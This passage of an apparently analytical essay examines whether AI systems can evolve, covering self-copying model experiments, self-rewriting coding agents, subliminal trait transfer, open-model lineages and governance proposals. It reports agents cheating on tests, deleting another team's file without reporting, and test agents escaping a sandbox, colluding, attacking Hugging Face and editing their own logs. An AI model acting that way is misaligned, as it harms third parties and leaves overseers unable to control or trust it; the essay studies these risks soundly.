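The first genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a model with about 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had errors that stopped them from reproducing, such as saving the new model under the name "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model". To find out whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added a long passage of comments, which the model copies but the computer ignores. In one offspring the word "ever" became "evs.", and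 all 20 of its children had the same misspelling.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this genome and the code around it. When asked to write their own, five other leading models and two open-weights models with about 30 billion parameters also produced genomes that worked for at least two generations. None of the smaller models that Hintze ran locally did.

#### Selection for better copying

Hintze deliberately made a bad replicator to see whether selection could improve it. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines of arithmetic, the "genes", which set the next model's size and how it trained. Damage to one of these lines changed the settings a little without breaking the program.

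A hundred models then competed, each with the same amount of computing, *B*. A model that used *C* for training could use the rest to make offspring, each of which took *R*, so it had (*B* − *C*)/*R* offspring, rounded down. With *B* = 40 units, *C* = 15.6 and *R* = 1, the first model had 24 offspring, of which only one or two were exact copies. The box drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, so a model could increase its share only by using less computing for training or copying itself more reliably.

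After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the change, each deleting a line break and so disabling two genes. One made the next model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. The population nearly failed early on, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models working in the first three generations.

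This population met Lewontin's three conditions without anyone judging the models' quality. In an earlier run, Hintze had instead picked parents by how few resources they used in training. That measure of success was only slightly wrong, but it favored a mutant that barely trained, which filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. The mutant's offspring couldn't reproduce, so the whole population died out in the next generation.

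#### What selection keeps and what drifts

Hintze then followed single lines of descent whose genomes contained extra material. One had a 64-letter table that controlled the player in a simple game, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player had a blind spot, so it had to remember what it had seen. By design, the program varied about four letters of the table in each offspring, and at each step Hintze kept the best-scoring offspring that could still reproduce. The score rose from 47.5% to 80% in 8 steps, passing the 77.5% that the best possible player without a memory would have scored, and reached 100% at step 107.

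Material decayed when Hintze did not select for it. Another genome contained 100 facts written as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of these lines had mutated (one now included "Sporo played at Wimbledon"), and the model answered 84 questions correctly. A third contained a short story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. This loss was not purely random drift, because selection in that line favored genomes that took less computing to copy, as shorter texts do.

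Even the copying machinery decayed in the game-playing line, which was selected only for its game score. One mutation doubled the computing needed for each copy. Another damaged the part that varied the table, so that it could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used. AI systems that developers select only for performance might lose other traits in the same way, including safe ones, even if no one selects against those traits. But larger models are trained quite differently, so the rate of decay in these tiny ones can't be used to predict how fast this would happen.

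#### When mutation stops

In another version, the weights were the genome. Each model wrote a short program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. At the highest mutation rate, which altered about one weight per child, most populations died out because broken copies accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve populations survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, the same two characters had appeared in the line that altered the weights, turning the rest of the line into a comment that the computer ignored.

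A line that stops mutating has an immediate advantage because it produces no broken offspring. If mutation ruined a tenth of a rival's offspring and improved none, the rival's numbers relative to the frozen line would fall to about 0.5% of their starting value in 50 generations. But the frozen line can't improve. Average performance at the block-catching game had started at 50% and stalled at 57% to 60%. When Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving exact copies no chance to reproduce, all 80 populations died out.

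Exact copies ended the search in these small populations long before a good design appeared, whereas in Harris's model of self-designing AI they help by preserving the best design once it has appeared. Hintze concludes that Darwinian evolution in such replicators may limit itself. This is some reassurance about AI systems that copy their own weights, but only while nothing else changes those weights.

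#### Could a full language model do this?

Hintze also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model from Alibaba. Its knowledge won't fit into a genome text, so the parent had to teach the child by generating text for it to learn from. Training on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) took two to three days on a single graphics processor. The child then copied the genome well, but on standard tests it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimates that making a hundred better copies would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

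That rules out hobbyists more than companies, since a hundred cards could do the same work in about 16 days. The loss of knowledge is the more serious obstacle, because it would probably grow with each generation.

A model could avoid both problems by copying its weights exactly and then fine-tuning the copy on data that it also passes on with variations. Hintze did not test this, and calls it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. Lewontin's conditions apply to both. If the fine-tuned copies differed, passed on their differences and reproduced at different rates, selection would act on them. Hintze's conclusion that large models are not on the path to evolution therefore leaves out the most plausible route. Hintze is more worried about very small models, which someone could cheaply evolve to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

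#### Alive in the way a virus is?

Hintze argues that the small replicators meet every part of NASA's definition of life except the word "chemical". They depend on the box for execution, training and sampling, but Hintze points out that no organism makes everything it needs. People need a mate and certain amino acids from food, and a virus relies on its host cell for nearly all the machinery it needs to reproduce.

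The comparison with viruses is fair as far as dependence goes, and it fits Spiegelman's RNA, which evolved with an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. But biologists who doubt that viruses are alive can accept the comparison and doubt that these models are alive too. It shows that the models can evolve, which the experiments had already shown.

Hintze mentions another difference from living things: an AI system designed the first replicator. Replicators may not always need a designer. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes work by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in which self-copying programs arose from random instructions, although the programs were far simpler than a language model.

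### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied selection to an agent that writes software, which is closer to a commercial product. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

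The system starts with an archive containing one agent, built around an existing model whose weights never change. At each step it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far. The parent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it takes a coding test and joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

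Over 80 steps, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Two agents in the best agent's lineage scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have reached that agent. Versions without the archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, did less well.

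Later agents inherited the gains through their code. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. An improvement that evolves with one model can therefore carry over to another that did not exist when the lineage began.

#### Breeding or something wilder?

Müller and colleagues see this system as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, while Boudry calls it breeding because people chose the tests. The experiments differ in what was inherited and in what determined which variants reproduced.

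| Experiment | What offspring inherited | What determined who reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Instructions that each program copied itself | Success in getting memory and processor time |
| Hintze's population | A text that the parent model wrote out | Reliable, cheap copying within a fixed budget |
| Hintze's block-catching line | The same kind of text, with a control table | A score that Hintze chose |
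| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code that the parent agent edited | Coding tests that the researchers chose |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | Prompts that another model rewrote | Profit under prices that the researchers set |

All five met Lewontin's conditions, so the conditions can't settle the dispute. Boudry is right that people set the selection criteria in the Darwin Gödel Machine, since its agents could not change the tests or the rule for picking parents. But each agent proposed its own changes, which a programmer would normally choose. The arrangement resembles Harris's model, in which people control reproduction but not design.

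Later systems automate more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole branch of descendants, an approach broadly in line with Harris's theory. Neither change makes selection blind, which would require agents to obtain their own computing power or survive by a measure nobody had chosen.

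People also set the prices in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. The 20 agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts, and altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so none could plan around the rule. Charging for long answers lowered accuracy from 37% to 10%, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder. When the market fined wrong answers instead, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

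They also ran a version without selection, in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more thorough. In terms of the Price equation, that would be change through transmission, and researchers without this comparison would have credited all of the improvement to selection.

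### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Breeders can remove a trait only if they notice it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can inherit a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say that its favourite animal is a cat.

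Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A model's liking for cats has an essentially arbitrary effect on the numbers it produces. A student with the same original weights has the same link between cats and numbers, so learning to produce those numbers also moves it towards liking cats. In an unrelated model, the same numbers would be linked to something else or to nothing.

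In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much kinship between teacher and student models matters, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a success when a student named its teacher's preferred animal more readily than every student in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference.

| Relation between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
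|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The percentages depend on the training settings tried, but chance would rarely have produced more than about 4% in the last row. A common origin therefore makes this kind of inheritance much stronger but is not necessary for it. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues kept only those frequencies and scrambled everything else, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

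Kinship between teacher and student mattered less with another method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities include those for animal names. Removing the names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect.

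Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues found the effect when fine-tuning all the weights, but in a different and much smaller model. The effect seems real but fragile, and developers can't assume it is absent.

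This kind of inheritance is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that abilities and hidden triggers can pass this way too. It adds that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired only the concept of owls, not the liking for them.

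These experiments test only one of Lewontin's conditions, heredity. The researchers created the variation, decided which model taught which, and stopped after one generation, so nothing evolved. But the results weaken one of the breeders' defences, because inspecting the training data for signs of a bad trait may not stop the student model from inheriting it. Testing the student can still reveal the trait if the testers ask the right question.

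The results also blur the boundaries between model families. Two sizes of Pythia can't be merged by averaging their weights, so a definition of species based on merging would separate them, yet a preference can pass from one to the other. With the method based on word probabilities, this inheritance ran mostly one way. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion but acquired little from any of them. Biologists can use interbreeding to sort animals into groups because it is mutual, but a mostly one-way relation can't sort models like that.

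## What is observed in released models and agents

### The family tree of public models

The best public record of descent among AI systems is on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists publish models for others to download. Many publishers state which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered data on 1.86 million models and used these statements to draw family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Granite had 18 direct offspring, but only two of them had offspring of their own. Some lines in other families run to nearly 40 generations.

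By February 2026 the site held about 2.56 million models. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) placed about 685,000 of these models in a network of parents and descendants.

| Kind of descendant | How developers make it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Train a small add-on and leave the parent's weights unchanged | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned model | Train the parent further on new data | 243,502 |
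| Quantized model | Store the parent's weights less precisely, to save memory | 124,908 |
| Merged model | Combine the weights of two or more parents | 14,455 |

Merged models make up only about 2% of the network, so most lines branch without rejoining. But a few merges can connect very large families. The largest connected group holds 44% of the models and includes several base models, which have no parents and so could be linked only through descendants with more than one parent.

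Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing models' labels and descriptions, such as licence, languages and task, rather than their weights. Related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. For example, if each child changed a random 20% of its parent's features, it would share 80% with the parent but only about 64% with a sibling.

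Siblings must therefore tend to change in the same direction. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases, and its task differed in 23%. When licences changed, they mostly became more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Parents often supported many languages, while their descendants tended to list only one or a few, usually including English. Documentation shrank by about half, and in about 30% of descendants it included a note that software had generated it.

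Mutations in living things mostly arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas on Hugging Face people chose the changes to models, or their software made the same change for everyone. Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, explain the trends. They may be right, but a consistent change from parent to child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. To show selection, researchers would need to find that models with permissive licences have more descendants than models with restrictive ones.

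A licence also reveals little about what a model can do. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, tracked whether fine-tuned models inherit the ability to handle images together with text. When the parent had this ability, 66% of its fine-tuned offspring were labelled as having it, compared with 0.2% when the parent only generated text. Some of the other offspring of image-and-text models may have kept the ability under a different label, so the true rate of inheritance could be higher.

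About 60% of the image-and-text models had no recorded parent. The ability to handle both images and text mostly entered a family when developers released a new founding model, and it then spread among that model's descendants. A single model was the parent in 28% of the recorded cases where one image-and-text model was fine-tuned from another. Heredity is therefore strong, but the ability seldom arose through small changes to existing text models.

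Most models have few or no descendants, and a small minority have a disproportionate share. Wei and colleagues found that about one in twenty of the derived models in their network had recorded descendants. They scored each model that did from −1 to +1. A model scored −1 if all the new models in the next 90 days branched from its parent instead, and +1 if they all built on it and not on its parent. The average was −0.53.

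Developers usually return to the same well-known models instead of building on one another's modifications, so improvements have little chance to accumulate along a lineage through selection. The pattern is closer to repeated breeding from a few prize animals than to evolution in a wild population. A model's popularity may also depend as much on its developer's reputation as on its own features.

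Both studies miss descent that nobody documented. For example, Hugging Face's data contain no direct link between Qwen2 and Qwen3, two successive versions of Alibaba's model. The trees therefore leave out some of the most important steps, and they don't include models whose weights companies keep private.

### What companies and users keep

Outsiders can at least see which private models a company releases and withdraws. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. On this view, training one model is like the development of one animal, and selection happens when developers keep some models in service, or use them as parents, and abandon others.

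Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, so this is one trait on which such selection could act. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from one company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

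Gray Swan hopes the tracker will help businesses judge the risk of using a model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But the results don't show that buyers select against cheating. That would require models to gain customers or successors because they cheat less, and price, speed and ability could easily matter more. Buyers may not notice the cheating, and specialists miss cases too. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds.

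Gray Swan's figures can't show whether markets breed docile AI, as Boudry and Friederich argue they do. InternetUA reports that open-weights models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. Because other developers can build on these models, a tendency to cheat could reach many descendants if it survived fine-tuning, which the test did not examine.

The history of GPT-4o is better evidence that users can affect whether a model survives. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to the older model's warm manner, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign, saying only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

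The protests thus kept GPT-4o in service for about six more months. Hendrycks describes this kind of effect, in which a system lasts because people find it hard to switch off, and it did not require GPT-4o to want anything. Lasting longer is different from leaving more descendants, but OpenAI said the complaints had influenced the personality of later models, so some of what users liked may have passed to GPT-4o's successors through the developers' choices. OpenAI has also selected against a trait, withdrawing a GPT-4o update within days in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company made all these decisions, so this was still breeding, though users had more influence than the company had planned.

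### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. PBS reports that two models powered the agents and that OpenAI had reduced their safety restrictions for the test. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas early accounts said they were looking for the answers.

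According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), OpenAI's agents in the incident had discovered that they could leave messages for future agents. Later agents could therefore inherit what earlier ones had learned, a form of heredity. Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance of this kind. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, likewise found that cheating can spread between agents by example, without anyone copying a model.

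There was also variation, because the agents used different models and tried different approaches. Repeated selection is much harder to find. OpenAI launched the test runs, so an agent did not get more copies of itself by discovering a useful trick. Useful messages may have influenced more agents than useless messages did, but that would be selection among ideas, not among AI systems. Some earlier incidents happened during training, when success does change a model's weights, but Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover them.

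The attack is much stronger evidence of agency. The agents worked together for days on plans that their operators had not approved, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Biologists explain why a worker bee dies defending its hive by kinship, since the bee's relatives carry many of the same genes. The agents had no such evolutionary history. Many ran on the same weights and all faced the same scorer, which may be enough to explain their cooperation. Their cooperation also suggests that the rival in a conflict could be a temporary group of instances with a shared problem.

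Some experts reject the idea that the agents went rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport says such systems are designed to get around restrictions and break into servers in this test, and blames OpenAI's carelessness. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent was not really "running amok". In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to.

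These explanations account for the hacking better than for the cooperation, since OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart. But they fit the finding that the agents' aims were closely tied to the test. The incident therefore shows that an assigned goal can be enough to bring agents into conflict with people who had no part in assigning it, but not that the agents had a lasting goal of their own.

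It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and deception. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. Some cases also become known late. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of agents colluding on 12 more websites. The researchers believed these agents belonged to a separate group that had permission to use the web and had not needed to escape from anything.

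### Invasive species and computer viruses

In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (*TIME*, September 2026), Billy Perrigo takes the attack as a sign that an AI could soon escape, and he recommends using invasive species to understand the risks.

The comparison is useful because an invader doesn't have to be hostile or clever. Australia's sugar industry imported cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles. They have since spread across much of northern Australia, where they poison native animals that try to eat them. The toads also kept evolving, with longer legs at the edge of their range, and that edge eventually advanced about five times as fast as it did at first. People could easily have removed the first hundred or so toads, but removing all their descendants is now practically impossible.

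Biologists distinguish between arriving somewhere new and establishing a population there, which many arriving species fail to do. OpenAI was still running the July agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems. To establish themselves, the agents would have needed their own supply of computing power and enough copies to survive attempts to remove them. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have copied themselves and, in the case of Hintze's tiny models, inherited mutations, but the attack on Hugging Face did not show that AI systems could sustain a population in the wild.

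*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a sufficient level. That report came out before the July attack, so its finding does not rebut Amodei's warning.

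AI systems also differ from toads in what they need to survive. A toad can live on the insects it finds, but a large model needs specialised servers, whose owners may notice that someone else is using them. An agent could avoid this problem by copying only its instructions and notes and paying to use a company's model. But the company could close the agent's account if it recognised what the agent was doing.

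Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. Some even change their own code to evade antivirus software. Yet after decades there has been no true catastrophe, because defenders update their protection long before a virus reaches every computer. He allows for one exception, an AI system that improves itself too fast for defenders to respond, but finds this very implausible.

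This history is reassuring about software that copies itself, but less so about software that can redesign itself. A virus that changes its code usually changes only its appearance, and its authors have to supply any new abilities. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. It checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. A security researcher registered the address, which halted most of the spread. WannaCry could not remove the check from its own code, but an agent that understood the problem might have done so within minutes.

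The outcome would then depend on which side adapted faster. Suppose defenders block each version of a worm three days after it appears, and its author needs another 27 days to write the next one. The worm would work for three days in every 30, or 10% of the time. If it could rewrite itself in one day, it would work 75% of the time. If defenders also used AI, as Boudry expects, and could block each version within an hour, it would work only 4% of the time. But defences only work where people install them. WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft had issued an update against the flaw that the worm exploited.

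Evidence of agents redesigning themselves is much better in the laboratory, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, than outside it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled only 24 of them as self-modification, and even those may not involve an agent building a successor. The low number doesn't rule out a population of agents that redesign themselves and hide well, because users are unlikely to report agents they haven't noticed. Such a population would still need computing power, so unexplained server use might reveal it sooner than user reports would.

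## What each description implies for policy and for relations with AI

### Controlling what gets copied

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, so people could prevent it by interfering with any of the three. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base the safeguards in *Evolvable AI* on this idea. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they recommend measures that "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures".

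The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes a gate that would prevent an AI system from deploying itself or setting itself up on a server without a person's approval. Treating variants as genetic material would mean recording the origin of every fine-tuned add-on and merged model and reviewing it before use, much as laboratories track dangerous microbes. To change the selection pressures, developers would routinely test for deception so that deceptive systems left fewer copies. The proposals also include licensing, staged releases and outside audits.

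Tests for deception are the least dependable of these measures because, as Harris's model shows, selection may favour systems that deceive their testers. Developers could keep some tests secret and never use them in training. But they would eventually have to act on a bad result, and withdrawing models that fail is also a form of selection.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says human control over the reproduction of AI must be centralised and "absolute and complete", because imperfect control selects for systems that escape it. This warning applies mainly to populations that are already multiplying. If it applied to all AI systems, the proposal would be hopeless, because no safety measure is perfect. Before a population is established, imperfect controls can still reduce the risk. Suppose AI systems make 100 attempts a year to establish themselves on other people's computers, and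 each attempt has a 10% chance of founding a lasting population. At least one would almost certainly succeed. Controls that stopped 99% of the attempts would cut the risk to about 10% a year. Over ten years the risk would still be about 63%, so imperfect controls would mainly delay such a population.

Centralised control would also give whoever held it great power over everyone else. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) suggests another approach, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation water. She found that users often manage a shared resource well when they help make the rules, monitor one another and punish small offences lightly. This works best when people recognise their neighbours and expect to keep living beside them. An AI agent that could copy itself under a new name might escape its reputation, so the approach would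 need a reliable way to identify agents.

### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Regulators would also have to decide which systems need such controls. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in law without measurable thresholds. In July 2026 they proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties, all of which an ordinary customer-service agent might have.

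| Property | How a customer-service agent might have it |
|---|---|
| It can replicate or start new instances | Software starts more instances when more customers write in |
| Changes persist and pass to later instances | New instances read notes that earlier ones left |
| Something produces variation | The agent rewrites its notes and instructions |
| Something selects among variants | The company keeps the version with the best customer ratings |
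| It can act on its surroundings | The agent can browse the web and run programs |

How dangerous a system with all five properties is depends partly on how its next version is chosen. If a manager reads the ratings each month and picks the next version, the company is breeding its agent. If software makes the choice automatically and nobody reviews it, a system with the same five properties is much closer to evolving without supervision. Assessors should therefore also ask who could stop the cycle and whether those people would notice a reason to.

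Rana and Singh would allow an agent to be released only under certain conditions. It could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. It would run in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), and each variant would carry a revocable digital signature. Independent logs would record its riskier actions, and it would have to pass predefined shutdown tests in settings unlike those it was trained in.

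The attack on Hugging Face suggests that independent logs might matter most of these conditions. A rule requiring a closed test environment would have changed little, because OpenAI's agents were already in one and got out. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, recounts that the agents also falsified transcripts of their commands and edited their own action logs.

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records covering each agent's prompts, memory, tools, add-ons, merges, settings and the reward models that scored it in training. If someone found a serious fault in one model, a regulator could use the records to find its descendants, as food companies trace a contaminated ingredient. The records should also identify the models that produced the training data, an important route of inheritance that Rana and Singh's list leaves out. In the experiments on subliminal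 learning, a preference passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.

One assessment before release would not be enough, because an agent that revises itself could have different properties within days of passing. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run.

### How much precaution?

Müller and colleagues think governments should act without waiting for proof that uncontrolled evolution is near. In their reply to Boudry, they cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They add that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since the possibilities include the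 collapse of society.

Boudry answers that people who apply the principle count the dangers of a new technology but tend to overlook the dangers of doing without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led countries to burn more fossil fuel and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He also cites the decision by Denmark and other countries to suspend AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

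These examples are stronger objections to the worst-case rule than to the Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures and so already requires some weighing of costs. The worst-case rule would let the most pessimistic expert decide. It can also support opposite policies, since an expert who thought the worst outcome was a dictatorship building powerful AI first could use it to argue for going faster.

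Boudry doesn't reject precaution altogether. He mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a longstanding critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are terrible and irreversible. Boudry concedes that if some experts are right about AI, even enormous benefits would not justify risking civilisation. But he doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether they are right, because that also depends on what it means for something to have goals.

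The two sides nevertheless agree on the most important measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. This is easier to justify than most restrictions because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. Suppose uncontrolled evolution would do 100,000 units of harm. A ban that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth up to 1,000 units. If the ban also prevented useful products worth 10 units, it would still be worthwhile even if the true reduction were fifty times smaller. Restricting all open weights might sacrifice 2,000 units of benefit, which would outweigh the same estimated reduction in harm. The dispute over precaution therefore matters most for broad measures that would sacrifice large benefits.

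The choice of description also affects when regulation should start. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on machines that evolve physically, argues that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, especially if large numbers of them cooperated as ants and wasps do. If that is right, governments that wait for human-level AI before regulating may start too late.

### A speed limit that doesn't depend on evolution

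Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier as a whole.

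The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, such as how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This puts him closer to Boudry, who sees developers as breeders, than to Hendrycks, though he doesn't argue from selection or heredity. He agrees with Hendrycks that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but believes a company can also start a "Race to the Top", for example when its new hires tell rival companies that they chose it for its safety practices.

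The proposal would still slow an evolving lineage by lengthening the time between generations. In Lo and Zhao's example of a population that inherits what it learns, adding 60 days to every three-month generation would increase the time needed to adapt from five and a half years to about nine. People would have longer to notice the traits that selection favoured, though the wait wouldn't change which traits those were.

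A waiting period after each new model could cause only a limited delay, because developers would continue their research with the previous model, which might be only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain.

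Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop, and he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 85. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the delay over six generations of models would total only 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants an early pause and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether China would cooperate, and neither question depends on whether AI is a lineage, a species or a rival.

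### Containing, protecting or welcoming a new species

The species description has led people to recommend opposite policies. Suleyman wants to keep AI from becoming a species. In the 2025 opinion piece *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he proposed "humanist superintelligence", systems that are far better than people in particular fields, such as medicine or energy, but remain permanently subordinate to humanity. Narrower systems might well be easier to contain, but companies would have to give up the general-purpose agents that many customers want.

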